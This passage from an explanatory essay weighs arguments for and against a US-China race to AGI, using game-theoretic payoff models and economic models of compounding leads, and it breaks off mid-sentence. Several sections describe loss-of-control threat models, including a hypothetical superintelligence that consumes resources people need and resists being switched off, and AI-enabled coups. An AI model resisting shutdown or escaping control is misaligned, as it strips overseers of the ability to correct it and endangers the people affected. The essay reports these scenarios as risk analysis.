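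The national version of this view is about countries, so it does not require any company to be especially virtuous. Anthropic argues in a policy paper about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI so that they, rather than authoritarian governments, shape the rules for it. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would advance quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share AI's economic benefits or confront a superior military.

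Aschenbrenner added that a lead would make AI itself safer. In *Situational Awareness* he argued that a country two years ahead could give up some of its lead during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were under control, but a country two months ahead would hardly dare to. He thought AI companies' security was far too weak to stop China from stealing their work, and expected the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028. Amodei made a similar point about leads to the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States and China were about even, both would have rational economic and military reasons to keep advancing, and almost nothing would hold them back.

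He therefore wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. In a passage that Stefan Bauschard quotes in *The Race to What?* (2026), he warns that Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if those projects escaped disaster, he expects that their lead would enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

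Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, told Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute that the company's models were six to nine months ahead of China's. He thought the lead might be about 18 months if Chinese developers did not train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Amodei hopes slowing down will give safety researchers an extra year or two. That is longer than his own company's estimated lead, so democracies do not have that much time unless they first stop distillation or reach an agreement with China. In his essay, he calls for both. He also supports stronger protection against theft and tighter controls on chips, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

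Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, offers a way around the limit. He argues that America's advantage in compute, about nine times as much as China's, matters more than a lead of a few months in research. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. The United States could spend the same half unit on research and still have 8.5 units to run AI in its economy and armed forces, against China's half unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. It could also speed up its research again if necessary. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

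Slowing American development might also slow China's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that less capable American models would leave Chinese companies with less to learn from. Parrack adds that rushing has not always made American companies faster, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. But his argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and China might pool its compute in one project while American compute is split among companies.

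Neither government welcomed Amodei's plan. Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026) that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Romero writes that Beijing dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

### What "leading" would mean

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of or how China would turn one into military domination. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or AI in more of its factories. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard would worry much less about leaderboard rankings than about a specific gap, such as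 Chinese AI that could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or repair.

Fearon's objection applies to Amodei's example of drones, since people still have to manufacture even an excellent design and train an army to use it. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, makes a similar point about organisations. When three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, they had to redesign their jobs and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. An army or an economy would have to make far larger adjustments.

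Amodei's defenders can reply that a general lead matters because nobody knows in advance which specific ability will be decisive. If AI takes over AI research, the country with the best models might find that ability first. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the national version of the view depend on an intelligence explosion or something close to it. Under slower progress, China's manufacturing strength could matter more than a several-month lead in models, and the United States would protect itself better by building drones and defences.

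Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he turns to China he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. He does mention loss of control in the Chinese case too, since he expects Chinese projects to neglect safety. But the contradiction is harder to resolve in his hope for an American lead, because getting the most advanced systems first would not protect democracy if nobody could control them.

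Bauschard shares the concern, also found in the Amadori model, that a country about to lose the race might attack first. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI projects, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. The entente of 2024 would have looked to Beijing much like an attempt at world domination, even if its members sincerely wanted to spread democracy. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's hope that democracies could turn their AI superiority into "a durable advantage".

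### Who promotes the race

AI companies also talk about China because it helps them get what they want from Washington. A paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, which one of them summarises for Transformer, traces how the industry has used the idea of a race. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In a later essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

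Others used the race to ask for public money. The heads of Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both companies won contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy, and shortly afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer put the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

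None of this proves that the race is imaginary. The paper acknowledges that some of its advocates are sincere, and a person can profit from a true warning. Anthropic's behaviour is also hard to explain by profit alone. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and Amodei says that its support for export controls has caused trouble with partners it depends on. But those controls also hold back its Chinese competitors, so its motives are hard to separate.

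People have used the race to justify different policies. Andreessen used it to argue against safety rules, while Amodei uses it to argue for a limit on how far democracies should slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts the race and still supports regulation, arguing that measures such as outside audits would be only a slight burden. Even someone who fully believes in the race can therefore reject most of what the industry has used it to justify.

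The China researcher Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and mainly want to use AI to strengthen manufacturing, health care and other parts of the economy. If he is right, American companies may be hurrying to beat a government with a different goal, although a Chinese company could still build AGI without its government having planned it.

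## The view that nobody gains by racing

A government that fears a rival will dominate the world through AI can still have good reasons not to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a mistake even for the likely winner. They consider only the state's own interest, not humanity's, and for much of the argument they accept what supporters of racing believe.

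In this view, a state is racing, not just competing in the ordinary way, if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. It therefore avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

### Why racing looks like the obvious choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. AGI, or AI of similar power, is technically feasible soon.
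2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is already racing, or probably will.

Suppose that all four are true, and that two states must each decide whether to race or hold back. The paper gives each state a score of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0, because the state that held back is then at its rival's mercy.

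A state that expects its rival to hold back can score 3 by doing the same or 4 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it can score 0 by holding back or 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. Both states therefore race and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how someone can think that an AI race is terrible and still want their country to join it.

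### Three changes to the scores

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the scores, first lowering the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think supporters of racing underestimate its dangers. Besides a takeover by AI that pursues the wrong goals, they list four other possible catastrophes: someone might use obedient AI to seize power, a frightened rival might start a war, a series of disruptions might cause societies to collapse, or people might gradually hand over power to obedient AI systems. Better technical methods for controlling AI would directly address only the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals. The other risks also require laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time and public debate.

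Next, they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Finally, they raise the score for holding back together from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate would avoid a race and could also agree on safety rules, share research and reduce the risk of war.

| Scores | Both hold back | One races alone (racer, other) | Both race | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
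|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 each | 4, 0 | 2 each | Race | Race |
| With greater dangers | 3 each | 4, 0 | 1 each | Race | Race |
| With doubts about dominance | 3 each | 3, 0 | 1 each | Either | Race |
| With gains from cooperation | 5 each | 3, 0 | 1 each | Hold back | Race |

Only the last change gives a state a reason to hold back. After the second change, racing never leaves a state worse off and protects it if its rival races, so a nervous government would still race. The last change would be enough without the other two, since the score of 5 for holding back together is higher than the original 4 for racing alone. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that cooperation is worth more than winning. The paper describes many things that rivals could cooperate on, but does not estimate how likely they are to cooperate.

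The final version is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each state wants to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. With the final scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. But this threshold depends on the size of the scores, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only their order matters. If the state left behind scored −20 instead of 0, the order would be the same, but the threshold would rise to about 91%. A government that regards defeat as a disaster could therefore accept the whole argument and still race.

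### Why speed leaves less time for safety

Much of the case for the first change rests on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the highest level of capability that it can develop or use safely. Its capability frontier is the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range. Safety research extends the range, ordinary AI research advances the frontier, and evaluators try to work out how close the two are.

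If a developer can safely handle models only up to level 22, and evaluators warn that its next model will be at level 23, it has to wait until safety researchers have extended that range. Carlsmith calls the ability to wait "capability restraint". A developer under too much pressure from rivals to wait gains little from the warning. Much safety research, including tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden goals, produces warnings of this kind, so racing makes that research much less useful.

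Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers learn most from the most capable models, and those models can increasingly do safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that what matters is how much time researchers have at each level of capability. If racing doubles the speed of progress, each model has half as long to contribute to safety before a more capable one replaces it. Suppose researchers need four months with a level 21 model to learn how to handle level 22. They finish in time if a new level arrives every six months, but if one arrives every three months, they run out of time at this level and again at the next.

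A developer could make up for this by assigning twice as many people, or twice as many copies of its AI, to safety. But in a race, it would have to take them off the work that keeps it ahead. Legislatures and diplomats would find it even harder to double their speed.

### What could happen to the likely winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from the beliefs of racing's supporters. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If the United States began a race on these grounds, they argue, China and Russia would see its project as a threat to their existence and might try to stop it with cyberattacks or a limited strike on its data centres.

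Better security would not solve the problem. If spies could steal the American project's work, its rivals would keep up and the United States would gain little by racing, but preventing the theft would give those rivals more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out. Other governments might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large would be visible in its construction, energy use and supply chains. Or China might hold off on attacking because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

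The last possibility is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build a long lead and then use part of it to work on safety. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a long lead would tempt China to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that an American government would have to want to use its lead for safety, and they observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

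Rendall and his co-authors, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, group the dangers into three: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. The simplest is losing the race, since at most one country can win. A country that starts a race and comes second will have encouraged its rival to build the AI it feared.

They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would deliberately attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. That could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Governments can count an enemy's planes and missiles but not the abilities of its AI, so both sides in a crisis might expect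 to win. One side might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. If AI made weapons faster, leaders would have less time to discover such mistakes.

A country that won the race and avoided war could still be unable to control the AI it had built. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this danger grows with the advantage the AI would give. A superintelligence that could defeat the armed forces of the great powers could also defeat those of the country that built it. To give its owner such an advantage, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to test ways of controlling it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the AI need not be hostile. It might pursue a goal that used up resources people need, and resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving the goal. No government would then have the advantage the country had raced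 for.

Katzke and Futerman add the danger of an AI-enabled coup, which they count as a harm to the United States because a race meant to protect democracy could end it. But a president or chief executive who expected to be in control might see a coup as a benefit. A race can therefore be bad for a country but not for the people who decide whether to start it.

### When a mutual halt would be stable

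*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that calculates how bad losing control would have to be before a selfish state preferred to stop. In the model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, can each race towards superintelligence or pause to put safety first.

If the winner keeps control of its AI, it scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states score −C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. A state that pauses never loses control, but one that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing it, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers.

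The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states, Δ, and on an uncertainty term, σ. If both race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Even a tiny lead guarantees victory when σ is close to zero, but the contest is more like a coin toss when σ is large. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost equal to 0.15 of capability.

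Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The paper's formulas imply that this is worth the risk if C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma. A mutual pause is stable because neither state wants to break it, but a mutual race is also stable because a state that stopped on its own would have only an 18% chance of winning. Above about 8.9, each state would stop whatever the other did.

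More uncertainty makes stopping easier, because sprinting then improves a state's chances less. If σ doubles to 0.2, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize also makes stopping easier. With σ back at 0.1 and W at 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

When one side has a clear lead, the laggard is the obstacle to a joint pause. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, with σ at 0.1 and W at 1, it will probably win anyway and has little reason to take risks. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard will not join it until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, a careful leader pauses while a reckless laggard tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion", and many American opponents of a slowdown fear it from China.

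These thresholds also show that critics of racing disagree about how losing control compares with losing the race. When the winner takes everything, a C of 1.6 means losing control is much worse for a state than losing the race. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that a state concerned with its own survival treats the two as equally bad. In the Roussel model, that would make C zero, and both states would race. Katzke and Futerman reach a different result because they also count war and domestic tyranny, which the model leaves out.

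Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause makes AI completely safe, which favors a halt. They introduce σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula one of the states always builds it, so σ covers less uncertainty than this description suggests. They acknowledge other simplifications, including that the game is played only once and ends as soon as someone wins.

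They conclude that there is limited room for a moratorium at present, but think it is growing because more people fear losing control of AI. Their examples include polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's seven authors. The C that matters most is the one perceived by the people who decide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026), President Trump said in September that he had no concerns about the speed of AI progress, although his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was among the advisers most worried about an intelligence explosion.

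### A rival that races regardless

These arguments are all weakest against a rival that would race whatever anyone else did. Even with the final scores in *Against racing to AGI*, a state facing such a rival scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what that state should do. They mention that extinction might be much worse than an enemy's victory, which could change the answer, but their main reply is that no rival is certain to race. A state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and can also influence the rival through agreements or threats.

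Katzke and Futerman offer an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. The United States would go ahead and accept a 10% risk to all of humanity.

Small changes to the example reverse the decision. The United States should stop if it can reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%. It should also stop if going ahead carries, say, a 15% risk of a ruinous war, because the combined risk would be about 24%. A government therefore needs to know how likely its rival is to race, and how much its own choice affects that. It can hold back without being certain that its rival will too. In the scores that Katzke and Futerman use, each state gets 10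 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. Holding back is the better choice if the rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. The threshold is this low because they give mutual restraint a very high score.

Supporters of racing often take the rival's choice as given. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found that the commission gave no evidence that China's government wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage. An American project might cause the race it was supposed to win, much as the first atomic bombs pushed the Soviet Union to build its own. Mateusz adds that both countries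 could end up worse off even if a decisive advantage proved impossible. They would face each other with powerful AI weapons, neither daring to attack, and a proxy war might escalate.

The United States may look to Beijing like a rival that will race regardless, but Washington has not acted as if it cares only about winning. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and an industry source told the Los Angeles Times that most of his administration wanted to accelerate. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. Yet Rendall and colleagues note that Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It also showed interest in agreeing limits on AI with China in spring 2026. If even this administration is not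 certain to race, it is hard to be sure that China will.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China certainly wants to lead in AI, but that is different from rushing to build superintelligence to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that claims of such a race by China come almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States, and that neither China's public statements nor its visible investments supported them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download, neither of which they would expect in a real race. Kyle Chan and Mateusz both found that China's leadership was mainly interested in applications of AI. This evidence covers only what China does in public, and a secret programme would not show up in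 it until it grew too large to hide.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government appears to be. Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI company Zhipu said it wanted its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese developers now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company that automated AI research to reach AGI might start an intelligence explosion without planning to.

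China's leaders have begun to talk about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping raised the danger in June 2026, and at the World AI Forum he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework of rules, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, a research institute that wants AI development to halt, compiled these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection is not neutral.

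In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay with a stronger warning that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to claim that the Chinese leadership has never heard of the danger. But it may express only the journal's view, and it did not call for AI development to slow down.

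China's government has rejected proposals for a slowdown, including Amodei's, as an American bid for dominance. In the Roussel model's terms, China may believe that C is high and still refuse to pause, because it does not trust the United States to pause too.

The United States is in a similar position, with officials who fear the technology and a president who fears losing. Two states would behave this way in a trust dilemma, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would keep going even if the other stopped. We cannot tell which it is from their rejection of a slowdown. We could learn more from how one of them reacted to proof that the other was holding back, but neither has yet given the other such proof.

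Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account gave few details. Keeping people involved could lower the risk of an accidental war, but it would not slow either country's research.

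## Do early leads grow or shrink? The economic models

A government deciding whether to hold back needs to know what happens to a country that falls behind. If technology spreads quickly, the country may fall a few years behind and then catch up, but if being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead, the country may never recover. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the leading country's economy could grow until it dwarfed all the others. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, 2026) models two competing blocs of countries to work out when the gap between them closes and when it keeps widening.

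### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same, so an economy eight times the size of another will still be eight times its size after a century.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this because a country could manufacture its workforce. At present a rich country can quickly build more factories, but it takes about twenty years to raise someone to work in them. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, a country can turn output directly into labour, which produces more output, which pays for still more labour. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

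Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t),

where Y0 is the size of an economy at the start, Y(t) is its size at time t, and k is a constant. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 1 and two economies start at sizes 1 and 0.5, so the larger leads by 2 to 1. When t is 0.5, their sizes are 2 and about 0.67, and the lead is 3 to 1. When t is 0.9, their sizes are 10 and about 0.91, and the lead is 11 to 1. As t approaches 1, the larger economy's size approaches infinity in the formula, which is impossible in reality, while the smaller economy approaches 1, the larger one's starting size.

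The smaller economy is always exactly one unit of time behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. Davidson gives a more realistic example. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If both economies later double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. So for one country to produce over 99% of output in this way, economies must come to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks that advanced technology might eventually allow doubling times of weeks.

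He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes the dispute. The economist Charles Jones and others argue that the tasks AI is slowest to improve will hold everything else back. In a model that Davidson later built with co-authors, however, growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

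### Why the leader would need half the world economy

The equation treats each country as if it grew in isolation, but countries trade, so Davidson argues that the relevant size is that of a whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other 75% of the world economy could keep trading and grow faster than the United States. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output, because then no combination of the others can be larger.

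A leader in AI might pass that mark. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and Davidson supposes that AI might produce a similar rise for its leader. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 72% of the world total. With the same relative growth, China would produce about two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it near half of world output.

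Allies could also produce more than half of world output together. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5%, but the group would fall below half if Australia left.

A bloc with more than half of world output would still depend on others for essential goods. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leading bloc would still have more than half of world output afterwards, so it could threaten to stop trading and demand terms that preserved its lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. If its economy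 were doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss.

### Copying the leader

The third objection is that followers can copy, and Davidson is much less confident about his answer to it. Countries behind the frontier can buy, imitate or steal technologies that others had to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model made similar systems much easier to build, even though the company kept its methods secret. Selling access to a model also lets rivals train on its answers, and exporting robots lets buyers take them apart.

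A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid many of these sales, even though they would make its own country richer. Its companies would be competing fiercely to make them, because AI needs workers, factories and raw materials to be useful. If the United States led in AI, most of these would still be in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI teaches workers in German factories to build advanced robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

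Davidson therefore thinks a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A democracy that tried this would make everyone poorer, including its own citizens, and would have to exclude friendly countries. He thinks two groups might try anyway. One is a small faction that has used obedient AI to seize power in the leading country and can block any trade it likes. The other, which he considers more likely, is a US-led alliance that extends existing chip export controls so that it can outgrow authoritarian countries.

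Some members of the alliance could later use the same strategy against the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first bloc might refuse for fear of being left behind next. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop part of it from breaking away.

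In the comments on the post, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson had overestimated copying. People take months or years to buy a product, study it and work out how to make their own. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, people elsewhere would still copy at the old speed, and whatever they copied would be obsolete by the time they finished. There would also be less to steal, because few people in the leading country would know the important secrets once AI did the research.

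Davidson replied that the followers would have powerful AI too. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with extra clues. But the two were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have superintelligence for months before anyone else, while Davidson had assumed that other countries could buy or build something nearly as good. Davidson accepted that with a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion, the leader might move too quickly for Germany to keep up by using Chinese AI. But he expected software progress to slow eventually, after which Germany would get equally good AI. If the leader still needed years to build its industry, Germany might catch up during that time. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the software progress, so the leader would already have most of the industry that mattered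 by the time Germany had equally good AI.

The disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to build factories and robots compared with how long the lead lasts. Kokotajlo thought that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he added that the United States would probably catch up quickly because it has so much more compute.

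### Space, and a single company

Even a country that produced 90% of world output might not keep its lead. Davidson points out that once it had discovered everything there was to discover, its growth would slow and others would catch up. The country could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage that nobody could copy.

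Davidson is unsure whether claiming space would increase a country's share or only preserve it. A country with 60% of world output might build 60% of the spacecraft and claim 60% of the energy. It would get much more only if arriving first let it keep others out, and other countries would have good reason to stop it before then. Much of this argument depends on technology that nobody has, and it matters mainly for whether an already overwhelming lead would last.

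A single company would face a more immediate obstacle, which is its lack of physical capital. Even if it gained a temporary monopoly on the best AI, and so controlled nearly all the world's skilled thinking, Davidson argues that it would also need more than half of the world's physical capital to outgrow everyone else. He values the world's existing factories, machines, buildings and other physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion of robots and factories that could build copies of themselves, it would need nine doublings to exceed that, reaching $512 trillion. If its monopoly lasted another nine months, they would have to double every month.

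When he wrote the post, Davidson expected such capital to double about once a year just after AGI, so nine doublings would take about nine years. He later decided that he should have counted from the end of an explosion in software, when the company would have better AI and could design robots that multiplied faster. He still thought a company would probably fail, but found the idea "surprisingly plausible". A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that helped its rivals. But it would have to persuade its own government not to interfere while it built an industrial base larger than the country's.

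Davidson calls all of these conclusions speculative and deliberately leaves out war. Winter-Levy replied to the post with his point about nuclear deterrence. Another reader answered that a country with most of the world's output would eventually have the technology to disarm everyone else. Until then, the leader could not safely dominate the nuclear powers, however rich it was.

### Decisive economic advantage

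Sytsma studies the same danger without assuming explosive growth. In his "decisive economic advantage", an early lead in AI compounds through the economy. The gaps in productivity and income widen until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this is defined without reference to conquest. The leader would have the resources for dominance but might lack the military means or the desire.

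The model follows a leader and a follower through three gaps. Technology is how good each side's AI is, deployment is how widely its economy uses that AI, and hardware is the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. Each gap is a logarithm, so a gap of 0 means that the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about a hundred times as much. If x, z and h stand for the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and y for the gap in income, they change each year as follows:

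- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)
- Deployment: dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start that fades after three months to two years. The outcome then depends on the other terms.

The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λx is negative, the follower gradually catches up in technology by copying and doing its own research. At −0.14, half of the technology gap closes in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows because the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI faster than the follower can copy. Sytsma treats this as the mark of an intelligence explosion.

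The gaps also affect one another. β measures learning by doing, in which a country whose hospitals and factories use AI everywhere collects data and experience that improve the AI. ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. μ measures how much of an income advantage the leader turns into extra hardware. τ measures how much deployment slows when a country wants to use more AI than its hardware can run.

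### When a gap widens

With plenty of hardware, only technology and deployment matter. If λx and λz are both negative, each gap would close by itself, but together they can keep each other open. The gap widens if

β·ρ > λx·λz.

The left side measures how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other, and the right side measures how strongly copying and wider adoption close the gaps. Suppose the leader has a deployment gap of 1. Learning from that deployment can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|, which can in turn sustain a deployment gap of βρ/(|λx||λz|). If the new deployment gap is larger than 1, the process repeats and the lead grows.

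Sytsma illustrates different futures with several sets of values. In the "scaling wall", AI progress slows and followers copy quickly. In the "flywheel", followers copy almost as quickly, but use and improvement reinforce each other very strongly. The table applies the condition to these two futures and two others.

| Scenario | λx | λz | β | ρ | β·ρ | λx·λz | With plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
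| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Gap closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Gap widens |
| Flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 | Gap widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Gap widens |

In the scaling wall, a deployment gap of 1 sustains a technology gap of only 0.2, which sustains a deployment gap of 0.08, so the lead shrinks. In the flywheel, the same deployment gap sustains a technology gap of 4.5, which sustains a deployment gap of about 20. The flywheel matters to Sytsma's argument because its λx is negative. A lead could become decisive even if technology kept spreading to the follower and AI never took over improving itself. In the intelligence explosion, λx·λz is negative, so even the weakest reinforcement makes the lead grow.

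The "stable gap" seems to contradict its name. The gap would widen if hardware were unlimited, but in that scenario the leader runs short of hardware, and the condition becomes

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ).

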